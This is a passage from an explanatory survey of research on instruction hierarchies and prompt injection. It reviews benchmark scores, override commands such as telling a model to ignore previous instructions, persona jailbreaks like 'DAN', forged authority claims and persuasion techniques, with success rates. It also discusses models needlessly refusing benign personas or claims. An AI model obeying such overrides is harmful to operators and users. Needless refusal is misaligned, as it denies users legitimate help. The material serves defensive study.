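The first row is somewhat reassuring for operators, because keeping a bot on its subject is one of the most common uses of a system prompt. When users' requests conflicted with the system prompt, models were least likely to follow rules about whether they could use tools. They obeyed a ban on one named tool 89.5% of the time, a ban on all tools but one 70.4% of the time, and a ban on every tool only 53.2% of the time. The accuracy rule they followed least often, at 68.7%, was to keep required details in a report when the user wanted them left out.

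The thyme rule belongs with rules about language, wording and format. Models kept such rules fairly well against users, but broke them about half the time in the tool track. They complied with the rules in 46.2% of cases when planted text asked for a disclaimer at the end of the reply, and in 45.9% when it asked for a change of language. Planted text that told the model to close other customers' support tickets succeeded much less often, with 94.0% compliance with the rules.

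Models may judge an instruction partly by how much harm it could do, and overlook the trivial ones. But developers also train models specifically against leaks and unauthorised actions, and McCauley and colleagues can't rule out that this training raised some of the scores. A model might then refuse to close the tickets because closing them looks dangerous, without noticing that the instruction came from the wrong source. The format rules are probably a cleaner test of the hierarchy because there is no safety reason to refuse a disclaimer, and a planted saucepan is similarly harmless.

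Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 are exceptions to this pattern. Both scored 100% in every category of the tool track, including format. GLM 5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, shows the pattern more strongly than most models, scoring 91.8% on whether a tool may be used but 38.0% on format.

### How the request is worded

In the user track, McCauley and colleagues compared direct requests to break a rule with indirect ones. If the system prompt bans the word "example", a direct request is to say the word, while an indirect request is to explain what "e.g." means and give a couple of examples. Mean compliance was 85.8% for direct requests and 83.1% for indirect ones.

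The overall difference is small, but some models scored lower when the request was indirect and others scored higher. Grok 4.20 with reasoning dropped from 96.3% to 86.3% and Claude Opus 4.6 from 95.5% to 89.2%, while Qwen rose from 52.1% to 57.9%. Unlike a direct request, an indirect one doesn't make the conflict explicit, so the model has to detect that an ordinary answer would break the rule.

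The user is never malicious in the tool track, but the user's wording still affected compliance, which averaged 67.7% when the user named the tool to use and 71.6% when the user described the desired result. McCauley and colleagues suggest that a clear goal gives the model something to return to after it reads the planted text.

They also presented the planted instruction in four ways, each building on the one before. The plain version, which adds the instruction to the end of the legitimate content, had a mean compliance of 75.4%. Compliance was 69.6% with formatting that makes the instruction appear to stand outside the tool's output, and the same when the text also acknowledged the legitimate content first. It was 64.0% when the text also asked the model to pause its task and do something else. Because the additions are cumulative, these figures don't show the effect of any one of them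 alone.

Of the four versions, the plain one is the most like a simple suffix, and models still failed to resist it about a quarter of the time. The more elaborate versions succeeded more often on average but sometimes worked less well than the plain one. For example, Grok 4.20 with reasoning resisted the plain version 50.6% of the time and the request to switch tasks 77.2% of the time, perhaps because such an open demand is easier to recognise as an attack.

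### Firmer system prompts

Operators control the wording of the system prompt, but not what users write. McCauley and colleagues tested system prompts at three levels of firmness on 99 shared scenarios, all with direct requests. The first level only states the rule. The second adds strengthening clauses, including an instruction to ignore attempts to override it. Mean compliance rose from 78.3% to 93.2%, and Qwen's more than doubled, from 33.1% to 70.6%.

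At the third level, the system prompt also gives the model a scripted refusal to use, and mean compliance fell to 85.0%. DeepSeek V3.1 fell from 88.6% to 41.1%. To pass, a reply now had to keep the original rule and also give the scripted refusal, so a model that kept the rule but refused in its own words would fail. The published averages don't separate these failures from broken rules, so the drop doesn't show that stricter prompts cause more overrides.

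A scripted refusal is also a poor defense against a suffix. The user in these scenarios asks only for something forbidden, so refusing withholds no legitimate help, but refusing a prompt with a suffix would leave the benign request unanswered.

Warnings in the system prompt about tool output helped more steadily. Mean compliance was 63.4% with no warning, 69.3% with a short one and 76.2% with a detailed one. Grok 4.20 with reasoning rose from 31.0% to 88.9%, but Amazon's Nova 2 Lite rose only from 31.6% to 35.2%. The detailed warning also narrowed the gap between the plain version of the planted text and the request to switch tasks, from 14.8 points to 7.9.

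### What these scores leave out

Neither track quite matches an appended override. The user track has no benign request, only a direct request for a forbidden word. The tool track has a benign request and an unwanted addition, but the addition is labeled as coming from a tool instead of the user. The benchmark therefore doesn't measure how often a model will answer a harmless question and keep the operator's rule while ignoring a sentence that someone else added to the user's message.

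Each scenario also has a single user turn, so an attacker can't pressure the model over a long conversation. The templates are fixed, whereas a human attacker could see an attempt fail and try something else. When the same scenarios were run five times, a model's overall score typically varied by less than a point, and by 2.5 points at most. A new set of templates could change the scores by much more.

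The percentages also aren't estimates of how often overrides happen in real products. McCauley and colleagues chose the categories to diagnose weaknesses and weighted them equally, but the operator of a recipe site may care about format and use no tools. That operator would learn more from one row of the table than from the overall ranking.

### Scores for newer models

Developers publish their own results in system cards, which describe a model's safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a score of 99.99% for resisting users who try to override system or developer instructions. The model scored 99.79% for resisting malicious instructions in third-party content, up from 96.23% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol had already failed on only about 0.05% of direct attacks, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

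These scores are far better than most on IH-Benchmark, but they measure resistance to different attacks. OpenAI's attacks come from GPT-Red, a model it trained to find weaknesses in other models. OpenAI also used GPT-Red to write prompt injections for training GPT-5.6, and it continued that approach with Astra. The 99.99% is therefore good evidence that Astra resists GPT-Red, but weaker evidence that it resists attackers who use other methods.

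Results were worse in an outside test by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks. The test used 1,810 attacks hidden in the material that agents work with. For Astra with its safeguards on, OpenAI reports an estimated 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had a lower rate on Gray Swan's benchmark, 2.0% after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder. Opus 5 also withstood every attack in 129 browser scenarios. The two companies' Gray Swan results are only roughly comparable because the attacks and safeguards may have differed.

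All the Gray Swan and browser figures concern text that an agent encounters while working. Of these results, only OpenAI's direct-attack scores concern a user who tries to overrule a system prompt. IH-Benchmark covers Google's Gemma 4 models but not Gemini, the company's main product. Newer models are already out. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and OpenAI published its system card for GPT-6.2 eight days later.

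How many attempts a figure allows matters a great deal. If each attempt succeeds with probability *q* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

At OpenAI's failure rate of 0.01%, an attacker who made 10,000 independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, though. VentureBeat reported that on one set of tests in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, where the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be about 95% after 15 attempts, but the measured figure was 78.6% even after 200. Presumably attacks succeeded quickly on some tasks and almost never on others.

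In a restricted coding environment, the same model withstood all 200 attempts. It also scored 100% on the tool track of IH-Benchmark, where the attacks come from templates and don't adapt. An operator who relied on that score alone would have badly overestimated the model's resistance to attacks on a graphical interface.

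## Direct commands to disregard the rules

In the plainest style of attack, the user writes in the suffix that the earlier instructions are void, that new ones have replaced them, or that the task is finished. On the recipe site, for example, a user would ask how long to boil an egg, then tell the assistant to disregard its previous instructions and leave out the word "thyme".

That suffix contains a request to leave out the word and a statement that the operator's rules no longer count. *SoK: PIAtlas* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) classifies prompt injections by how attackers construct them, and puts both parts under "instruction manipulation", along with emphasis such as marking a command as important. The paper reports this kind of manipulation in 99% of 4,663 attack templates from public benchmarks, which is true almost by definition because every injection has to give an instruction.

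Under the instruction hierarchy, adding a command to disregard the rules should make no difference, because a request to omit "thyme" conflicts with the operator's rule just as much without it. If adding the command changes how often the attack works, the model is responding to the wording.

### Why a model might obey

Developers train assistants on many examples in which someone gives a command and a good reply carries it out. A command to disregard the rules resembles those commands because it is short and clear. It is also the most recent instruction, which in ordinary conversation often replaces an earlier one. Damianakis and Psounis attribute the success of such commands to this training, combined with models' poor ability to distinguish instructions to follow from text to read.

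A model probably needs some skill at following instructions before the attack can work. *Early Approaches to Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Prompt Injection Defense* (Sandoval, Fenchenko and Chen, 2025) describes experiments from 2022 in which GPT-2, an older model, often wrote something related to the attacker's command without carrying it out. *Self-Study Reconsidered* (2026) tested newer open-weight models on documents containing instructions to abandon the requested task. Compliance with one such instruction rose from 26% for a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters to 74% at 4 billion and 95% at 32 billion. Greater skill at following instructions evidently did not help the larger models decide which ones to follow.

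### The GPT-3 experiments

In 2022, GPT-3 applications put the developer's instruction and the user's text into one prompt, with no role labels. The security company Preamble privately reported the prompt injection vulnerability to OpenAI on 3 May, according to its *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). That November, Perez and Ribeiro published measurements using 35 application prompts from OpenAI's examples page, to which they added commands to ignore the instructions and output a fixed string.

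The attack succeeded 13.8% of the time on text-ada-001, the weakest of five GPT-3 models, and 58.6% on text-davinci-002, the strongest. Writing the command in capitals didn't help, as it succeeded 40.7% of the time compared with 43.6% in ordinary type. Adding a separator raised the rate from 43.6% to as much as 58.6%. Attacks using a harmless string succeeded 70.0% of the time, compared with 49.3% and 58.6% for two violent or hateful strings. Attempts to extract the developer's prompt succeeded less often, 23.6% of the time with the best of three wordings and 2.9% with the worst.

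Except for the extraction attempts, these attacks were goal hijackings, so the figures don't measure how often GPT-3 would have answered a question properly while breaking one minor rule.

Sandoval and colleagues reproduced the attacks on 1,260 variations and found hijacking rates of 18% to 31% on three smaller GPT-3 models. The rates in their tables, 24% for Davinci, the largest model, and 26% for Ada, the smallest, don't support their claim that Davinci is about four times as vulnerable as Ada. Perez and Ribeiro's results do show a fourfold gap, but between models that differed in training as well as size.

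Current models resist direct commands much better, as IH-Benchmark's results for direct requests show, though those models also had role labels to go by.

### Weak and strong instructions

*Hierarchical Alignment* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) varied how firmly the operator and the user each stated their instructions. Its main experiments used two small open-weight models, Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The tasks came from the benchmark in *IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which had found that how strictly an instruction was worded easily influenced how models resolved conflicts.

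In one task, the system prompt instructs the model to identify the language of the user's message and answer in JSON, but the user asks for a summary of a text, also in JSON. The system prompt and the user message each have a weak and a strong version. The weak system prompt states only the task and the format. The strong one adds that the model must output only the language name and must not let any other instruction in the user's input affect it. The weak user message asks for the summary, and the strong one adds that the output must contain only the summary. In all four combinations, the correct reply is the name of the language.

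Both models could do the tasks, but conflict cut their scores sharply:

| Task | Qwen, no conflict | Qwen, conflict | Llama, no conflict | Llama, conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the language | 95.8 | 4.5 | 100.0 | 0.6 |
| Translate | 72.1 | 16.3 | 72.0 | 7.2 |
| Extract verbs | 70.5 | 0.1 | 84.4 | 21.2 |
| Follow formatting rules, one turn | 88.4 | 33.5 | 79.6 | 13.8 |
| Follow formatting rules, several turns | 89.8 | 26.6 | 81.6 | 20.3 |

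All scores run from 0 to 100, but they measure different things. The translation score, for example, measures overlap with a reference translation, so a score of 72 doesn't mean 72% of replies were correct.

The worst combination was generally a weak system prompt with a strong user message. On language identification, Qwen's performance collapsed when the user message was strong, but a version that Yang and colleagues had trained on conflicts still scored 84. Translation benefited mainly from a firmer system prompt, and the best score for any version of Qwen was 44, with a strong system prompt and a weak user message. Without extra training, Qwen failed at extracting verbs in all four combinations, even those with a strong system prompt.

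A "strong" user message in this experiment makes an exclusive demand but never tells the model to ignore the system prompt. Given the weak user message, a model might try to compromise by putting both the language and the summary in its JSON. The strong message is firmer in tone and also rules out that compromise, which makes the conflict more direct. The experiment is good evidence that exclusive demands are harder to resist, but it doesn't test whether telling the model to ignore its rules has any further effect.

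### Repeating the command

Yang and colleagues also tested conflicts over two turns. In their example, the system prompt forbids commas, and the user asks the assistant to summarize an encyclopedia article about a person using at least three commas. The user then asks a follow-up question about that person. The user demands commas only in the first message in one condition and in both messages in the other.

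When the system prompt stated its rule plainly and the user repeated the conflicting demand, accuracy fell below 15% for most versions without the new training. Models recovered more often when the demand appeared only once. A firmer system prompt helped them recover but wasn't enough against a repeated demand.

Yang and colleagues interpret this as a failure to stay consistent over a long interaction. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that the models were reacting to the user's last message alone, which opposes the rule only when the demand is repeated. A third condition, with the demand only in the second message, would distinguish between the two explanations.

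### Whether more force helps

In *Decision Hijacking*, Wu and Lim (2026) tested the command to disregard the rules separately from the request. They used Jev, a model that chooses from a list of actions and reports a probability for each, but doesn't write text. In each of 510 cases, they placed a malicious request in a tool's output, worded it in five ways, and ran each version five times.

| Wording of the request | Times Jev chose the attacker's action, out of 2,550 |
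|---|---|
| Plain | 51 |
| Marked as important | 56 |
| With an instruction to ignore everything earlier | 0 |
| With both additions | 0 |
| Rephrased conversationally | 34 |

The cancellation weakened the attack. It also lowered the average probability of the attacker's action by 3.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 6.0). The counts of successful attacks are less reliable than they look, because the plain request succeeded in a majority of its five runs in only 11 of the 510 cases. Jev is also an unusual model, and Wu and Lim note that earlier research found that the same kind of phrase strengthened attacks on some text-writing agents.

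Text-writing models differ in how they respond to a command to ignore all previous instructions. In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) hid instructions in text using invisible characters and tested them with and without this command. With the command, compliance fell from 11.8% to 6.1% on GPT-5.2 and from 32.0% to 23.9% on Claude Opus 4, but rose from 43.7% to 59.6% on Claude Sonnet 4. The comparison is not quite fair, because models given the command always got full directions for decoding the hidden text, while the figures without it include tests with partial directions or none. The extra help could explain some or all of Sonnet 4's rise, and it makes the two falls more convincing because they happened despite it.

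In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), forceful override commands often succeeded on the first attempt against the small model Qwen3-4B, while GPT-5 tended to ignore them and continue with the user's task. Advice about forceful wording may conflict because people who try it on a small open model will see the opposite result from people who try it on a leading commercial one.

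How clearly a command is worded seems to matter more than how forceful it is. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) tested attempts to plant false information in an assistant's long-term memory. On GPT-5.4, a plain, explicit request and an urgent one both succeeded 97.5% of the time. The rates were 95.8% and 94.2% on Kimi K2.6, and 24.2% and 14.2% on Claude Haiku 4.5. Two vaguer wordings succeeded less than 10% of the time on all three models. *Self-Study Reconsidered* likewise found that the strictness of an embedded instruction mattered less than what it asked for and the form it took.

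Emphatic wording adds little, and telling a model to ignore its earlier instructions can backfire if the model has learned to resist such commands. Exclusive demands seem to help the attacker, at least on the small models that Yang and colleagues tested, probably because the model cannot satisfy both the demand and its system prompt.

### Whether an open attack is easier to stop

Commands to disregard the rules have a recognisable form, so developers can collect examples and train models to resist them. In 2022, Sandoval and colleagues put tags around the user's input and fine-tuned three GPT-3 models on examples where the correct output ignored any command inside the tags. The success rate of hijacking attacks fell to 0% on all three models.

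That solution suits a grammar checker, which should correct every sentence it receives, including a command to ignore its instructions. It doesn't suit the recipe site's assistant, which has to answer the egg question in the user's text. Sandoval and colleagues also acknowledge that later research found limits to defences based on fine-tuning.

Instructions to ignore what came before are also an easy target for filters. *AprielGuard* (2025), which describes a model for screening prompts, lists them as a named attack technique. The listing shows that developers know to look for them, but not how reliably a filter catches them.

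Attackers appear to have adapted, and those facing a live defence evidently didn't expect a bare command to be enough. Damianakis and Psounis compared the benchmark templates with 4,000 from LLMail-Inject, a competition in which people tried to get commands past the defences of a simulated email assistant. Obfuscation, which changes the form of a command to hide it from inspection, appeared in 69% of the competition templates but only 5% of the benchmark ones. Text imitating a trusted part of the conversation appeared in 76% of the competition templates and 35% of the benchmark ones. These figures measure how often people tried each technique, not how often it worked. Only about 2% of all distinct submissions to this competition and one other succeeded.

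They kept the command but disguised it. Instruction manipulation was still present in 99% of the competition templates. A defence that recognises only the familiar phrase can miss the same request in other words, as Wu and Lim's results illustrate. Jev never chose the attacker's action when the cancellation phrase was present, but did so 34 times when the request was conversational. If Jev had been judging the request by its source, removing the phrase should have made no difference.

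In *Evaluating the Instruction-Following Robustness of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2023) planted competing questions in search results, then added a phrase telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions. The phrase did the most damage to the three most robust of the eight models, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 2 and Vicuna-33B. The least robust models hardly changed, perhaps because they were already answering the planted question. Explicit commands to ignore instructions thus helped attackers against the better models of 2023, but hurt them against GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4. Such commands probably began to hurt attackers only after developers had trained models against them.

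### Commands the user is entitled to give

The user who switched from grams to ounces cancelled one named instruction, but a broader cancellation is easier to misread. Suppose the recipe site's operator requires the word "thyme" in every reply, and a user has asked for answers in French. The user then writes in English, tells the assistant to forget all previous instructions, and asks how long to boil an egg. The assistant should answer in English and include "thyme", because the user has the authority to withdraw the request for French but not the operator's rule.

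An assistant can get this wrong in several ways. If it takes "all" literally, it drops the word "thyme". If it treats the sentence as an attack and refuses, the user doesn't learn how long to boil an egg. If training has taught it to disregard every cancellation, it answers in French. That answer would pass a check for "thyme", but the assistant would have ignored a legitimate correction. A crude filter that blocks the phrase would keep the message from reaching the assistant, and would also block someone who wanted help proofreading an article about prompt injection.

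The system prompt that Zhang and colleagues suggest, reproduced in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026), ranks the system message first, then the user's current message, the conversation history and finally tool outputs. The new message therefore outranks the old request for French but not the operator's rule. The ranking doesn't help when a suffix cancels the request it is appended to, because both are in the same message.

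Yang and colleagues exclude conflicts between instructions of equal rank from their study because they consider them relatively rare in practice. That seems doubtful for a chat assistant, whose users often change their minds. The exclusion also means that a model could improve its scores by learning to ignore all cancellations, and the tests wouldn't detect that users could no longer correct themselves.

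## Personas, claimed authority and persuasion

Many jailbreaks give the assistant a reason to disregard its rules, which a bare command does not. People often group these jailbreaks together as role play or social engineering, although they work differently. With a persona, the writer asks the assistant to play a character to whom the rules don't apply. With a claim of authority, the writer claims to be entitled to lift the rules. With persuasion, the writer uses urgency, flattery or an appeal to experts to press for an exception, without disputing the rules or claiming authority.

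On the recipe site where every reply must contain "thyme", a user could end the egg question by asking for an answer from a chef who never uses that word. The user could instead claim to run the site and to have dropped the rule, or plead that they are in a hurry and that most cooks find the word annoying. To adopt the persona, the model only has to pretend, without believing any claim, and treat the operator's rule as if it applied to someone else. The claim of authority relies on the model believing something about who wrote the message, and the plea relies on it believing that the circumstances justify an exception.

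Only the claim of authority would justify dropping the rule if it were true, because the site's owner may drop it. A user who really is in a hurry still can't change the rule, and the site doesn't have to follow an imaginary chef's dislike of thyme.

### Jailbreaks collected from forums

The best-known classification comes from Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Listen To Me*. They gathered 448 jailbreak prompts from Reddit, Discord and specialist websites, and discarded prompts that forum users had voted down. Three researchers each read the prompts and proposed categories, then revised them together until they agreed. Two coders sorted the prompts. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.873, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

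Yu and colleagues tested the prompts on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2 by combining them with 161 questions that OpenAI's policies prohibited.

| Category | What the prompt does | Prompts | Mean success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual AI simulation | Asks the model to imitate another AI, or a more privileged or opposite version of itself | 218 | 27% |
| Role play | Assigns a character or an imagined scenario | 141 | 24% |
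| Structured response | Dictates the form of the reply, such as a program | 42 | 20% |
| Hybrid | Combines several of these methods | 37 | 29% |
| Disguised intent | Presents the request as research or a joke | 10 | 21% |

Role play in the narrow sense accounts for 31% of the prompts. Including imitations of another AI, which are also personas, raises the share to 80%. These shares describe what circulated on forums, and they count some ideas many times because the researchers kept every variant of famous prompts such as "DAN" ("Do Anything Now").

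The success rates differ little between categories. They also rest on a loose definition of success, which counts any reply short of a refusal, even one that contains nothing useful. GPT-4 resisted better than the other two models.

Yu and colleagues then changed or removed parts of a prompt that had worked on all three models. Renaming the character the model was told to play made little difference. Removing every description of the character as immoral, or every statement that it never refuses, cut the success rate by almost half. Much of this persona's effectiveness therefore came from an instruction not to refuse, which is a direct command presented as a character trait.

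None of the ten patterns in these categories involves claiming to be the operator. In the closest one, the user asks the model to simulate a version of itself with higher privileges. Forum users were probably trying to get around the model maker's rules in a public chat, which had no separate operator to impersonate. The questions were also harmful in themselves, unlike the egg question, and the models date from 2023.

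### Whether a title outweighs a role

*Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models defer more to social standing than to message roles. It used 100 ordinary writing tasks and six pairs of contradictory constraints, such as answering entirely in English or entirely in French. The role test put the constraint that should win in the system message and the other in the user message with the task. The social test put both constraints in one user message, attributing one to a chief executive and the other to an intern. Other versions of the social test set the journal *Nature* against a personal blog, and a majority of experts against a minority.

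If *R*<sub>1</sub> is the share of replies that satisfy only the constraint with the higher standing, and *R*<sub>2</sub> the share that satisfy only its rival, the score is

*R*<sub>1</sub> / (*R*<sub>1</sub> + *R*<sub>2</sub>).

Replies that satisfy neither constraint drop out. The three models in the social test, all from 2024, scored as follows:

| Model | System over user | Executive over intern | *Nature* over blog | Majority over minority |
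|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 14.4% | 54.0% | 57.3% | 65.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.6% | 32.4% | 36.8% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 47.5% | 70.0% | 73.2% | 77.8% |

Geng and colleagues conclude that social cues influence models more strongly than roles do, perhaps because training text is full of social hierarchies, while developers add system and user roles later. Their results support a narrower claim, because only the appeal to a majority clearly moved all three models in the expected direction. The social test varied the order of the constraints and which one had the stronger backing, so a model that ignored the backing would score about 50%. Qwen scored barely above that for the executive, at 54.0%. Claude scored 32.4% and 36.8%, which at face value means it sided with the intern and the blog more often than not.

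The role test lacks that balance, because the system message always came first and the user's constraint was always in the same message as the task. This layout could partly explain a low score. Neither test included a conflict between an executive's demand in a user message and a rule in a system prompt, which is what a claim of authority in a suffix would create. IH-Benchmark also suggests that newer models follow operators' rules more often, although McCauley and colleagues tested different rules and didn't test personas or titles.

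*Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025) looked for the same contrast inside a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using an enlarged set of 120,000 prompts. Simple classifiers could predict which constraint the model would obey from its internal activity just before it replied. The classifiers for the three social conflicts resembled one another, but those for conflicts between system and user relied on different features.

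Zeng also measured how far the words of each constraint pushed the model towards the first token of its reply. The two constraints pushed in opposite directions in 25.6% of the system-user prompts and 16.4% of the majority-minority ones. In those cases, the constraint that should have won did so 10.9% of the time when it was the system message and 71.7% of the time when it was the majority view. The model seems to have detected the conflict between system and user more often, but it seldom resolved it in the operator's favour. Zeng then tried to strengthen the system message by shifting the model's activity in the direction associated with favouring the majority. This failed because replies became shorter whether the system or the user had asked for brevity.

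### Persuasion without a claim to authority

In July 2025, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues reported in *Call Me A Jerk* that classic persuasion techniques raised GPT-4o mini's compliance with requests it should refuse from 33.3% to 72.0%. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) repeated the work on three reasoning models, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*. Every request was for help making one of six regulated drugs. For each of seven persuasion principles, they wrote a prompt that used the principle and a control of similar length, tone and context that did not. They ran 500 conversations for each combination of model, substance and prompt, or 126,000 in total. The persuasive prompts raised overall compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%.

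| Principle | What the prompt draws on | Control | With the principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Deference to experts or officials | 25% | 35% |
| Commitment | Consistency with an earlier, easier concession | 47% | 83% |
| Liking | Praise | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | A favour already done | 24% | 31% |
| Scarcity | Limited time or supply | 54% | 63% |
| Social proof | What others commonly do | 57% | 76% |
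| Unity | A shared identity | 23% | 45% |

Commitment had the largest effect, but it needs an earlier exchange in which the model grants a milder request, so a suffix in a single message can't use it in that form. The other six principles raised compliance by about 12 percentage points on average, from 34% to 46%. The study's "authority" prompts attribute the request to a famous person who has no more right to lift the model's rules than anyone else.

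Compliance with the control prompts ranged from 19% to 57% with the same models and substances, a wider spread than the gain from any persuasion principle. Incidental features of a prompt, such as its format or the scene it sets, evidently matter a lot. This is why the study needed matched controls, and Meincke and colleagues warn against treating the results as a ranking of the principles. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance rose from 6% to 66% between one pair of prompts on shared identity. The average gain for that principle across all three models was 22 points.

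The overall gain fell from 39 points in the first study to 16 in the second. Some of the fall may reflect better resistance, and the models' reasoning sometimes included descriptions of the tactic, such as "The user is trying to butter me up". But the first study used an older model without reasoning and included an easier request, to insult the user, so the difference doesn't measure progress. All three models in the second study are small, and their makers have since released newer ones. The researchers chose substances that the models sometimes refused and sometimes helped with, which left room for persuasion to have an effect. The compliance rates therefore aren't estimates for dangerous requests in general.

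A plea to leave out "thyme" contains nothing dangerous, so safety training is little help against it. But the user gains so little from leaving the word out that elaborate persuasion would look odd.

Persuasion can also corrupt the answer to a benign request without overriding any rule. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, asked eight models trivia questions and added a note attributing a wrong answer to a verified source. In every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, the note overturned 45% to 88% of the answers that had been correct without it. When the researchers varied the note's wording on the five open-weight models, a hedged suggestion always did the least damage and the "verified" version the most.

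They compared this with a user who claims to be an expert and endorses the same wrong answer. The user's claim had a smaller effect on most models, and deference to sources was partly separable from deference to users. In Qwen3.5, removing the internal signal associated with sources cut agreement with a wrong source by 69.6 percentage points and agreement with a wrong user by 16.8. Removing the signal associated with users cut agreement with a wrong source by 10.8 points and agreement with a wrong user by 41.6. Training a model to disagree with users who are wrong may therefore leave it too trusting of sources.

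A claim of authority suits a third party better than a persona does. A user who pasted in text from elsewhere would notice if the assistant began speaking as a pirate, but might not notice that a note about a verified source had changed the boiling time for an egg. Kumar and Chopra tested facts rather than rules, so their results show how such a suffix could mislead a user, not how it could override an operator.

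### Why a claim cannot raise a message's rank

In OpenAI's work on the instruction hierarchy, Guo and colleagues test a category of attack called impersonation, in which the lower-ranked message contains a fake system message giving the attacker authority. Impersonation is one of three sets of attacks they held out from training, along with attacks written by another model and attacks written by people. A reply passes only if it still satisfies the genuine higher-ranked instruction.

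This is the right standard because describing a message's role doesn't change that role. If the assistant dropped the thyme rule for anyone who claimed to run the recipe site, the rule would apply only to people who didn't know to make that claim. The real owner and any user who had heard of the trick could write the same sentence, so it wouldn't be evidence of who wrote it. Ignoring the claim barely affects the real owner, who can edit the system prompt.

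Operators can choose to have the assistant act on users' claims about who they are. For example, the system prompt might let users who identify themselves as staff have replies without "thyme". The assistant should then accept the claim, because the operator's rule permits it and the operator has accepted the risk that some people will lie. A code known only to staff would reduce that risk, but the permission would still come from the operator's rule.

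Models may act on a bare claim because they don't separate a text's role label from its wording. Ye and colleagues trained classifiers on models' internal activity, using passages of web text that were identical except for the role label, so the classifiers could learn only the label's effect on the model. When the researchers put text that sounded like a user inside a tool's label, the classifiers still rated it 79% to 88% likely to be a user's in three of the models. Explicit statements about a text's source could also mislead the models. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifiers measured the least confusion about roles to 70% where they measured the most.

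Some models may resist forged notices and commands to disregard the rules only because they have learned to recognise familiar examples. Ye and colleagues call this memorisation.

Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, separated the effect of a message's real role from that of a written label in 14 open-weight models. They put the same line, labelled as the operator's policy, in either the system or developer message or a user message, and paired it with a conflicting instruction from the user, a tool or a saved note. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, the models followed the line less often when it was in the system or developer message than when it was in the user message. When the line came first, this was true of every model, with and without reasoning, by 6 to 49 percentage points.

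Tool descriptions may explain this surprising drop. The chat formats put them in the system or developer message, so moving the policy there also changed the text around it. The drop disappeared in formatting tasks, which had no tools and are the closest match to the thyme rule. On OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, which learned the hierarchy in training, putting the line in the genuine role raised its success in those tasks by 11 to 14 points.

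When the policy came last, the gpt-oss models followed it in about 88% of decided replies if it was in the developer message and 54% to 63% if it was in a user message. The developer role clearly increased compliance, but the models still followed the policy more often than not without it. The experiment does not show that a forged policy beats a real one, because the policy in the user message never competed with a genuine operator rule. Laddha and colleagues also did not test the policy without its heading, so it is unclear how much of its success came from the claim to be policy.

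### What it costs to refuse

Most people who ask an assistant to play a part want a story, a practice interview or a livelier recipe, and most who mention their profession do so to help the assistant pitch its answer. Treating every persona and job title as an attack would fail these users and gain little, because the assistant can usually adopt the persona and still follow the rule. For example, it can answer the egg question as a gruff chef and still mention thyme. If the user's chef is supposed to hate the word "thyme", the assistant can drop that trait and keep the voice.

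Fiction sometimes changes whether a rule applies. Suppose the operator forbids false statements about allergens, and a user asks for a short story in which a cook lies about nuts. The story need not tell the reader anything false about a real dish, so a sensible reading of the rule may allow it. A ban on the word "nuts" would still apply, because the word would appear in the reply even if a character says it.

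A practical way to assess a user's claim about themselves is to consider what would happen if it were false. Someone who says they cook for a school and asks how long to boil 200 eggs may be lying, but answering would do no harm. If someone says they own the site and asks for the thyme rule to be lifted, agreeing would let an equally unsupported claim override the operator's rule. The assistant can use the first claim as context and give the second no weight, without accusing either person of lying.

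The test is harder to apply when a user's profession affects what the assistant should provide. A nurse may need a dosage that a hospital's assistant should not give to visitors, and refusing every unverified nurse would make the assistant useless on the ward. The operator can restrict access to staff or state which claims the assistant should accept. Even a genuine professional title doesn't make an instruction safe. *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions* (Omar, Agbareia et al., 2026) treats following an explicit but harmful order as a separate failure from bias or invented facts.

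Guo and colleagues rewrite harmless requests to look forbidden so that they can penalise needless refusals. In one task, the system prompt contains a password described as not confidential, and an assistant that refuses to reveal it fails. Similar tests could use a persona or job title for the user that conflicts with no rule, so that the only mistake is to refuse.

Ordinary users also hurry, say thank you and cite experts. If a user adds that guests are arriving in ten minutes, the assistant should keep the answer short. It can give the boiling time in one sentence that includes the word "thyme".

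## Small additions that look like ordinary requests

A suffix can conflict with a rule without mentioning it. If the recipe site's operator requires the word "thyme" in every reply, and a user asks how long to boil an egg and adds "just the number, please", the assistant can't follow both instructions. The user may not know the rule exists, and the suffix doesn't tell the assistant to disregard anything, ask it to play a character or make a claim about who is writing.

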